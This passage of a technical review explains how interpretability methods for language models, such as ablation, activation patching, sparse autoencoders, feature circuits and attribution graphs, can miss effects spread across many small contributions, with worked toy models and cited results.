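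To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring text until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured how much the output changed as they did so. The table shows some of their results for the C-LIME version of MExGen, which removes at most three units at a time, and for PartitionSHAP, an existing method based on Shapley values. Higher numbers are better, but they can only be compared within a row.

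| Model and task | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, one-sentence news summaries | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, news summaries | 26.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions about a paragraph | 56.4 | 38.5 |
| Flan-UL2, news summaries | 32.1 | 33.2 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP did better in the remaining one because it removes larger groups of text, which may reveal larger changes. Either redundant text or an effect spread over many sentences could produce that pattern.

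The differences between methods also indicate that some parts of these documents mattered more than others. If every token had contributed equally, removing any 20% would have had the same effect, and all the methods would have tied. The results therefore support using MExGen to find concentrated effects, but not diffuse ones.

Opposing units within a sentence can cancel out and give it a score of zero, and MExGen never divides such a sentence. Sentence scores also add little when the evidence is one weak word in each of 1,000 sentences, because each sentence contributes no more than its one relevant word.

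MExGen can also explain models that return only text, by measuring how similar the new output is to the original. This is useful for commercial systems but brings back the problem of thresholds. In the equal model, an analyst could remove any 12 of the 50 sentences without changing the answer. C-LIME removes at most three at a time, so the output would never change and every sentence would score zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities when the model provides them. Each sentence would then receive a small positive score.

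## Ablation: removing one part at a time

Ablation involves changing a unit and recording what happens, whereas gradients and attention weights come from a model running as usual. Researchers often use ablation to check other scores because it gives direct evidence of cause and effect. However, they usually ablate one unit at a time, and behavior produced by many small contributions hardly changes when a single unit is removed.

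### What replaces the unit

Zero ablation and mean ablation replace a unit's value with a constant, either 0 or the unit's average. Resample ablation and activation patching replace it with the unit's value on another input. Resample ablation picks that input at random, while activation patching uses one that the analyst wrote to differ from the original in one respect.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses two prompts. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer changes from Mary to John. Patching copies a unit's value from one run into the other, in either direction. Copying from the second run into the first tests whether the answer "Mary" depends on that unit. Copying from the first run into the second tests whether the unit is enough to bring "Mary" back, which Nanda considers much stronger evidence.

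The size of the score depends on the replacement value. Suppose a unit in the model with 1,000 equal units is present (value 1) on 90% of inputs and absent (value 0) on the rest. When the unit is present, zero ablation lowers the log-odds by 0.02. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0.9 and lowers them by only 0.002. Resample ablation lowers them by 0.02 one time in ten and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

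Zero ablation can also change a unit's value too much. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place each replacement value on a scale where 1 is the unit's original value, −1 is its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on a false one, setting it to 5 scores 0 and setting it to 4 scores −1. Setting it to zero scores −5, far outside the range the two statements produce. On real neurons, they found that the scores for zero and mean ablation varied from prompt to prompt and were sometimes well outside the natural range.

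### Removing one unit, then many

Removing any single unit leaves the equal model's choice unchanged, so a leave-one-out test of the choice gives all 1,000 units a score of zero, even though together they determine the choice. Removing units in groups reveals their combined effect. The last column divides each group's effect on the probability by the sum of its members' separate effects.

| Units removed | Log-odds | Probability of the answer | Does the choice change? | Group effect ÷ separate effects |
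|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.98 | 0.993 | No | 1 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.992 | No | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.953 | No | 3.0 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | 14.7 |
| 500 | −5 | 0.007 | Yes | 14.7 |

The log-odds fall linearly with the number of units removed. On the probability scale, removing 250 units together has almost 15 times the effect of removing each one separately and adding up the results. This difference comes entirely from the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities, although it looks like strong redundancy.

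The reverse test, adding one unit to the empty baseline, also leaves the choice unchanged, because it only raises the log-odds from −15 to −14.98. One of the two tests would have caught a redundant or an interacting unit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls redundant combinations OR gates, interacting ones AND gates and additive ones ADDER gates, and looks for all three in the part of GPT-2 Small that handles sentences like the one about John and Mary. The ADDER gates there mostly involved feed-forward outputs and often combined early layers with late ones.

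### Degree of responsibility

Elections raise the same problem. If a candidate wins 11–0, no voter could have changed the result alone, so a simple counterfactual test finds no cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, note that people would call the cause of such a victory somewhat "diffuse". They propose counting how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If the smallest such number is N, then:

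degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

In a 6–5 win, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 win, five others have to switch before a supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, each has a responsibility of 1/501.

In the equal model, an analyst has to remove 249 other units to bring the log-odds down to 0.02, at which point removing one more changes the choice. Each unit's responsibility is therefore 1/250, whereas its leave-one-out score was zero. Responsibility depends on the margin, unlike the Shapley value for the choice, which is 0.001 wherever the threshold lies. In the lopsided model, the large unit's responsibility is 1 and each small unit's is 1/500. Responsibility scores are not complete, since those in the equal model add up to 4.

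*Responsibility and Blame* also proves that the degree is hard to compute in general. Even when every variable has only two values, the problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The equal model is easy only because its units are interchangeable. The measure has some support as a description of human judgment. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, cites experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did.

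A responsibility of 1/250 does not show how the units combine. If a model had 250 units and any one of them were enough to produce the answer, each would also score 1/250.

### Three reasons for a null result

When removing a unit changes almost nothing, the unit may be irrelevant, but there are three other possibilities. It may add a small amount to the total effect. It may be redundant because another unit already performs the same function. Or later units may change their outputs to offset the loss.

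Two further tests can distinguish these, provided the analyst measures log-odds. The first repeats the removal while freezing the other units, holding them at their original values so that they can't respond. The second removes the whole group. The table gives the drop in log-odds in three invented cases. In the redundant case, either of two units is enough to contribute 4. In the self-repair case, one unit contributes 2, and a normally silent unit supplies 1.9 if the first is removed.

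| Case | Remove one unit | Remove one, others frozen | Remove the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small additive share | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Self-repair | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Freezing raises the score only if there is self-repair. Removing the units together does more damage than the sum of the separate removals if the units are redundant, and exactly as much if they are additive. Both tests need precise measurements, since a score of 0.02 is easy to mistake for zero.

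The analyst also has to know which units belong to the group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a silent backup and an irrelevant unit can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. Its method therefore removes a set of units already known to matter, then ablates each remaining unit and ranks them by how much their effects have grown. This takes two runs per candidate plus two shared ones. The method can find backups but not small additive shares. In the equal model, each unit is worth 0.02 before and after any removal, so no effect grows and the method finds nothing.

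### Self-repair in language models

In the best-known example, from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. They identified three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads. When Gong and colleagues measured this circuit again, removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the lead by another 0.57 logits. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined.

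In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of the model Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study until then. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to layer normalization, which rescales whatever remains, and partly to a sparse set of neurons. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. In newer measurements, normalization plays a small role. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization, and when Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backups still grew about 80% as much.

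Self-repair also varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that copy the correct name in six Pythia models. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the entire loss. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. They then repeated the experiment on new prompts with larger removals, and froze the main heads that respond to the removal. The table shows three of the six models. A negative loss means that the lead grew.

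| Model | Contribution removed | Loss, heads free to respond | Loss, heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the heads appear slightly harmful under ordinary ablation, but freezing reveals nearly their full contribution. In the three largest models, freezing caused a loss greater than the contribution removed, probably because it also disturbs later computation. The test is therefore better at detecting self-repair than at measuring it. Self-repair can also be spread across many heads. One head was enough to account for 90% of the helpful response among backup heads in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it took 34 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

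### Repair or counterweight

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the units that seem to repair damage are not reacting to it. They describe many of them as counterweights, units that always push against another unit in proportion to its signal. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the log-odds and a counterweight subtracts 60% of that, leaving 0.8. Removing the neuron also stops the counterweight from subtracting 1.2, so the output falls by only 0.8. Anyone who expected a fall of 2 would conclude that something had supplied the missing 1.2.

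The researchers tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. When the researchers varied the strength of those neurons, 68 of 81 later units responded roughly linearly, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. This is good evidence for a steady, proportional response on this task. The share of counterweights may not generalize, because the researchers selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

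Proportional opposition would make a diffuse effect harder to see. If a counterweight offset 60% of every contribution in the equal model, each ablation score would shrink from 0.02 to 0.008. The group-removal curve would still be straight but less steep, so it would look like the curve of a model with smaller contributions unless the counterweight were frozen.

### Redundant tokens in one attention head

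Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) found in *GIM* that, within a single attention head, removing inputs one at a time can hide their importance. Suppose a head's softmax turns attention scores into weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If the analyst removes the first token's score, its weight moves to the second token, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the analyst removes the first two tokens' scores together.

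The gradient is also zero, because raising one token's score takes weight away from the other, and the gain and loss cancel exactly. This is redundancy by the tests above, although Edin and colleagues call it attention self-repair. They found it was common in the language models they examined, where ablating a head's two largest scores together generally had more effect than the two separate ablations combined.

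Their method, GIM, changes how gradients pass backward through the model. It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. Tokens with other values then enter the calculation, so the cancellation is no longer exact. GIM also treats normalization as fixed and divides gradients wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Across seven models and six datasets, it gave the most faithful scores in most cases. Edin and colleagues say they can't prove that correcting for self-repair is the reason, and the temperature step sometimes made scores worse for one of the models. That step also can't help if every available token carries the same value, because the gradient is then zero at any temperature.

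Researchers disagree about whether to credit backups. Edin and colleagues would credit a unit that was already contributing, even if it was redundant, but not one that starts contributing only after an ablation. They compare the second case to the death of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Even if he would have died of cancer had he survived the shooting, cancer was not a cause of his actual death. Gong and colleagues reply, in effect, that a circuit without its backups gives the wrong prediction when someone tests it by ablation. Both positions are reasonable, since the first concerns what produced an output and the second concerns what would happen after an intervention.

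### Cancellation in attribution patching

Ablating every unit would take a separate run for each one. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass by multiplying the change in each activation by its gradient.

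The gradient estimate can be close to zero for a unit that matters. One cause is saturation in the attention weights. Another is that a unit's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, one hundredth of the true total.

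An improved version, AtP\*, corrects both errors. For saturation, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients for the rest. For cancellation, it makes one estimate per layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked. It then adds the absolute values of these estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.001. The result is 1.01/11, or about 0.09, close to the true 0.10. Blocking layers helps less when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

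These repairs address large errors in individual scores. To find the few units with the largest effects, Kramár and colleagues rank the estimates and then ablate the top units one by one to confirm them. They also patch random subsets of the remaining units to put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any single unit that the ranking missed. In the equal model, a limit of 0.03 per unit would be correct and might seem reassuring, even though the 1,000 units together contribute 20 to the log-odds. The analyst could detect this combined effect in the same runs by looking at the subsets' average effect, since patching 100 random units lowers the log-odds by 2.

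### Removing 30% of the neurons in GPT-2

Pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller, is ablation on a large scale. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 in 12 ways and tested each version on 300 sentences of the John-and-Mary kind. They chose which neurons to prune either at random or by the size of their weights (magnitude). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

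| Neurons removed | Accuracy | Correct name's lead (logits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
| 30% by magnitude | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| 30% at random | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102.1 |
| 50% by magnitude | 33.7% | −1.32 | 262.3 |
| 70% by magnitude | 42.2% | −0.69 | 18,934 |

Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads of the known circuit in place, but the name-mover heads' total contribution fell from +3.58 to −1.10, and the model usually chose the wrong name. The heads still copied names, but two of the main ones now gave 60% to 65% of their attention to the repeated name and at most 12% to the correct one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the lost neurons had supplied the context the heads need to find the right name.

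The result shows that a list of important heads can be incomplete even when every head on it survives. It does not establish that the missing influence was spread across many neurons. This version lost about 11,000 of GPT-2's 36,864 neurons at once, and the study did not remove neurons singly or in small groups, so a few dozen of them could have caused most of the damage. Random pruning also reversed the model's preference, which is mild evidence against dependence on a few particular neurons, but it comes from one random draw. The heads' change of target is an interaction, so this is not a clean case of contributions that add up.

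The paper is also inconsistent, because its methods section describes removing the neurons with the smallest weights, while its explanation of the result depends on having removed those with the largest. If the removed neurons had the smallest weights, the finding would be more relevant here, because a ranking by size would have marked them as the least important. Removing random portions of the same 11,000 neurons would help show whether the influence is diffuse. If it is, removing different portions of equal size would do about the same damage, whereas the damage would vary widely if a few neurons were responsible.

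### The cost of removing groups

Group ablation can reveal effects that single ablations miss, but there are far too many groups to test. The number of possible groups of 250 among 1,000 units has 243 digits. This doesn't matter in the equal model, where the units are interchangeable and removing any 250 changes the choice. In a real model, the relevant units are mixed in with many others. Suppose 1,000 of GPT-2's 36,864 neurons worked like the equal units. A random group would have to contain about a quarter of all the neurons to include 250 of the relevant ones. In the pruning study, removing 30% at random raised perplexity from 11.5 to 102.1, so a random group large enough to change the choice would probably also damage much of the model's other behavior.

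Ablating large groups also puts the model into states it never reaches on real inputs. Each replacement value may be normal for its unit, but 250 values from 250 different inputs form a combination that no input would produce. Taking all 250 from one input keeps them consistent with one another, but they may still conflict with the 750 unablated units. Performance could then drop more because of the unusual combination than because the units' contributions were removed.

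A control can reduce this doubt. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing the name movers produced a ranking that placed a true backup above another head about 94% of the time. Removing the matched sets produced a ranking slightly worse than chance. The backups' response was therefore specific to the heads removed rather than a general reaction to damage. Finding matched sets is much harder for a group of 250 units, because each candidate has to cause similar damage without containing many of the same units.

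## Sparse-autoencoder features and circuits: what pruning discards

Because testing groups of neurons takes too many runs, many researchers study features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find these features, which are directions that each represent one concept, so an effect spread over 1,000 neurons may come from only a few features. Researchers then draw a circuit of the features and connections behind a behavior, and prune it until a person can read it. A diffuse effect can be lost when the SAE reconstructs the activation or when the analyst prunes the circuit.

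### How an SAE treats weak signals

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues write an activation vector x as:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction the SAE has learned for a feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current input. The vector b is constant, and the error ε is whatever the features leave out. Their SAEs have 64 times as many features as the vector has coordinates, but only a few are active on any input. Training minimizes the squared length of the error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty is meant to prevent the SAE from using many small coordinates on every example.

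In the simplest case, the features are at right angles and the SAE has already learned the correct ones. If a feature is present with strength c and the penalty is λ per unit of activation, the best activation is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore slightly weakens strong features and leaves any feature weaker than λ/2 entirely in the error.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, apply this to a signal of typical size b spread at random over n directions. They prove that the expected squared length of the part the SAE recovers is at most:

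b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Here u is the cut-off λ/2 divided by b/√n, the signal's typical strength in each direction. As n grows, each direction gets less of the signal and the recovered part shrinks exponentially. The table gives exact values for a signal of size 1 and λ = 0.1, so the cut-off is 0.05.

| Directions sharing the signal | Typical strength in each | Squared length recovered |
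|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed strength) | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 4% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. They offer the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train. They tested features that standard methods would select as representing reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated 45% to 90% of these features. This fits the idea that SAEs keep a concentrated cue, such as the word "wait", and lose the more varied signals that accompany it. The result does not show how much of the reasoning signal ended up in the SAE's reconstruction error.

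The loss also depends on the weak signals varying independently. If 1,000 signals of strength 0.02 always appeared together, the SAE could learn their sum as a single feature. Its strength would be 0.02 times the square root of 1,000, or 0.63, well above the cut-off.

### What the error term contains

Marks and colleagues report that the errors of their SAEs account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. A small error can still have a large effect on the output. Suppose an activation contains one feature of strength 5 that doesn't affect the answer, and 1,000 independent features of strength 0.02 that each add 0.02 to the answer's log-odds. An SAE that drops features weaker than 0.05 keeps only the strong one. The error is only 1.6% of the activation's squared length, but it contains all the features that affect the answer, which together add 20 to its log-odds.

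Measurements on real SAEs also suggest that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to behavior. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs trained at the same point in Gemma-3 1B. Across three behaviors, reconstruction error had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of mistakes about the joint effects of features.

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits it into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. An SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and learned less interpretable features than one trained on the linear part, so missing features are more likely to be in the linear part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that general-purpose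 SAEs for Gemma-2-9b left more linear structure in their errors than SAEs trained only on clinical text. Specialized training can therefore help an SAE learn some of what a general one leaves out.

Only part of the error is useful to the model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions led to better text predictions than the original activations did. Restoring the part of the error aligned with the prediction lowered the model's loss by 0.111, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information. The predictions had improved because the SAE also removed the rest of the error. An analyst has to measure the error's effect on the output, because its size alone does not show whether anything important is missing.

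### How a dictionary can create spread

A larger dictionary can reduce the error but may also divide one broad feature into many narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a punctuation feature may become separate features for commas, periods and question marks (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for a feature that makes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produce the word "during". They wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with that word and found no feature active on all 12.

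Splitting a feature reduces the score of each resulting feature even if the model has not changed. If one feature adds 2 to the log-odds on every prompt, a larger dictionary might replace it with 40 narrow features, each of which adds 2 on one prompt in 40. Averaged over all prompts, each narrow feature scores 0.05, and the effective number of contributors rises from 1 to 40. Scoring each prompt separately avoids this because a single feature with a score of 2 is active each time, but it doesn't help if several similar features are active together and share the effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar dilution for a method that scores features from the model's weights, where each split feature gets only a fraction of the original score.

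A related problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in general features. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature for American cities that does not activate for New York or Los Angeles because more specific features represent those cities instead. An average score for the general feature would then understate how much the model uses the general concept.

Feature splitting may reveal little about the model itself. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that this kind of training cannot avoid splitting hierarchical concepts, so splitting is not evidence that the network lacks those concepts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no study establishing that the split features reported in GPT-2 Small play separate causal roles. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that larger SAEs keep about as many coarse features as smaller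 ones and add a longer tail of narrow ones, although it attributes part of the tail to limits on how many features can be active.

Changes to training can reduce the problem. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalize features that point in similar directions and are active together. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. An analyst who finds an effect spread across SAE features could check whether it is still spread out in a dictionary trained this way or in a smaller one.

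### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues use SAE features to trace how the small model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects:

1. They take pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is".
2. They rewrite the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream in each layer as features plus an error. Every feature and every error becomes a node.
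3. They score each node by the effect of patching in its value from the other prompt, which they estimate using integrated gradients with ten steps.
4. They average the scores over many pairs and keep the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. They then score and filter the connections in a similar way.

To test a circuit, they replace every node outside it with its average value and measure how much of the behavior remains:

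faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the average of the measured difference, and "nothing" means that every node is set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. They also test completeness by removing the circuit and measuring the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should be 0. This completeness is unrelated to the completeness axiom, under which attribution scores add up to the change in output.

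Both tests help show how units combine. The table shows their results for the earlier example, in which four units together add 4 to the log-odds, with one unit as the circuit.

| Effect | Faithfulness of the circuit | Faithfulness of the other three units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Redundant | 1 | 1 |
| Interacting | 0 | 0 |

In the interacting case, the circuit passes the completeness test without explaining anything, so an analyst needs both the circuit's faithfulness and the fraction of the effect left outside it. For an additive effect, the two sum to 1. In the model with 1,000 equal units, a circuit of ten units would have a faithfulness of 0.01 and leave 0.99 outside, so the tests would show that most of the effect was missing.

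In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the agreement behavior, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain even half of it. On this task, much of the behavior's apparent spread across many units came from using neurons as the units. Removing a few nodes eliminated the behavior, even with all the error nodes left in place. Those few nodes were necessary but not sufficient, as one would expect if the nodes formed a chain.

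The comparison favors the feature circuits, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because one error node is a whole vector and can contain many small effects. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance fell severely. The circuit they annotated by hand was also much less faithful than the best ones. To keep annotation manageable, they set a threshold of 0.1, which left a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. This circuit therefore describes a real part of the mechanism but doesn't account for most of the behavior.

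A circuit with a low faithfulness score can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could use gender to identify the profession. They found a circuit of 67 features and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where chance is 50%. Most of the unwanted gender signal was evidently in a few dozen features, and a threshold works well when the signal is that concentrated.

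### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trace a model's computation on a single prompt. They train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks. They then substitute these features for all the feed-forward neurons to build a replacement model. A replacement model with 10 million features, built from an 18-layer research model, predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

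To match the original model exactly on one prompt, they add the part of each block's output that the features miss as an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, so every connection has a well-defined size.

The resulting graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection and divide it by the total for all connections into the same node. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along all possible paths is:

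B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then keeps the connections that carry 98% of the remaining influence. The paper describes these thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between preserving important paths and producing a graph that people can read.

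They compare four node thresholds on one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of "International Advanced Security Group". "Completeness" has another meaning here. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. The last column shows how many nodes the same rule would keep in the model with 1,000 equal units.

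| Influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes in the acronym graph | Nodes in the equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 | 700 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 55 | 800 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 | 900 |
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 | 950 |

The acronym graph has a few influential nodes and many weak ones. Raising the pruning threshold from 70% to 95% makes the graph almost nine times larger, but would make the equal model's graph only about a third larger. An analyst can therefore prune the same graph at several thresholds to learn something about how concentrated a computation is.

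Good evidence suggests that the graphs reflect the original model, at least for short chains of influence. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. But the replacement model matches the original less closely over many layers, because small discrepancies compound.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Diffuse influence is only one possible reason for failure. Another is that the method freezes attention, so a graph cannot show why the model attended to a particular word. For example, when a model repeats the name "Sally" after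 the word "Aunt", the graph shows that the name came from earlier in the text but not how the model located it. When the prompt was an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

### Two pruning rules applied to small contributions

A fixed threshold and a share of influence fail in different ways. In the model with 1,000 equal units, a threshold of 0.1 deletes every unit's contribution of 0.02 and leaves an empty graph, which is obviously wrong. In the lopsided model, where one unit contributes 10 and 1,000 others contribute 0.01 each, the same threshold leaves a tidy graph with a single node. Only a faithfulness test would show that this node accounts for half of the effect and that the model would not give its answer without the other half.

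The 80% rule keeps 800 of the equal units. Together they contribute 16, which brings the log-odds to 1 and the probability of the answer to 73%, compared with 99.3% in the full model. The rule preserves the model's choice and most of the effect, but nobody can read a graph with 800 equally important nodes. Ameisen and colleagues find that even pruned graphs, which often have hundreds of nodes, contain too much information to interpret at once.

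The rule ignores signs, so keeping 80% of the influence may not keep 80% of the effect. In the cancelling model, 600 units contribute 0.1 each and 400 contribute −0.1 each, for a total of 20. All 1,000 have the same influence, so the rule keeps an arbitrary 800. The remaining contributions would sum to zero if it dropped 200 supporting units, and to 40 if it dropped 200 opposing units. An analyst can detect either error by comparing the signed total before and after pruning.

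### What an 80% rule costs in practice

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) make this comparison for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] in *DifFRACT*. Each of their graphs explains one feature's activation at one stage of generating an image. Before pruning, the contributions add up exactly to that feature's input, apart from a constant that they set aside.

Their procedure drops contributions smaller than 0.001 and traces at most 1,000 nodes back to their causes. It combines untraced features into "truncation-error" nodes, so most of their contribution stays in the total. It then adds up each feature's contributions across positions in the image or prompt and applies the 80% and 98% rules separately to text and image features. Error nodes are exempt from the 80% rule.

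Over 86 graphs, pruning raised the average error in the total from 7.9% to 12.4% for image features and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text features. In the worst cases the error was about 30%. Mazur and colleagues also report where the total came from, on average:

| Part of the total | Text features | Image features |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the graph | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 3.5% | 30.1% |
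| Model inputs | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Lost to the cut-offs for small contributions | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Removed by pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Pruning lost much less than 20% of the total, probably because error nodes were exempt and some of the discarded contributions cancelled each other out. For image features, the error nodes left a much larger gap than pruning did. Mazur and colleagues conclude that these graphs account for roughly half of the quantity they are meant to explain.

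The cut-offs also provide direct evidence that many tiny contributions can add up to a modest effect. For image features, the median discrepancy before pruning was 3.10, out of a total of about 50. Since the procedure discards only contributions smaller than 0.001, a loss of that size requires at least roughly 3,000 of them, and more if their signs differ. These contributions therefore made up about 6% of the total in a typical graph.

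Pruning kept a median of 493 of about 1,010 nodes for text features, compared with 310 of 900 for image features. Mazur and colleagues explain that the influence of text features is less concentrated, so it takes more of them to reach 80%. Their predictions were also less reliable for weak connections, where pairs of features with similar predicted influence could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

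### Reporting the remainder and grouping nodes

Defenders of these methods can reply that the methods measure what they discard. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 is visibly incomplete, and error nodes show how much of a computation the features miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 weak features that the SAE drops, the error node would have a score of 20, which would pass any reasonable threshold and probably make it the largest node in the graph. Weak features that the SAE keeps are easier to lose, because each has its own node and falls below the threshold separately. Combining all the pruned nodes into one "remainder" node, much as Mazur and colleagues do with untraced features, would keep their total visible.

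This reply answers the objection that pruning hides the size of a diffuse effect, if the analyst reports the numbers. It doesn't explain the effect, because an analyst can't interpret a remainder node. A small remainder can also be misleading, because opposing contributions may cancel on one prompt but not on another. Reporting the sum of the absolute contributions alongside the net total would reveal the cancellation.

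Grouping can recover some of the meaning. Ameisen and colleagues manually combine features with related roles into "supernodes", such as one made of six features that promote words beginning with D. A group of 40 units that each contribute 0.02 would together contribute 0.8 and exceed a pruning threshold of 0.1. Grouping works best when the spread comes from feature splitting, because the narrow features then share a meaning. Ameisen and colleagues warn that manual grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

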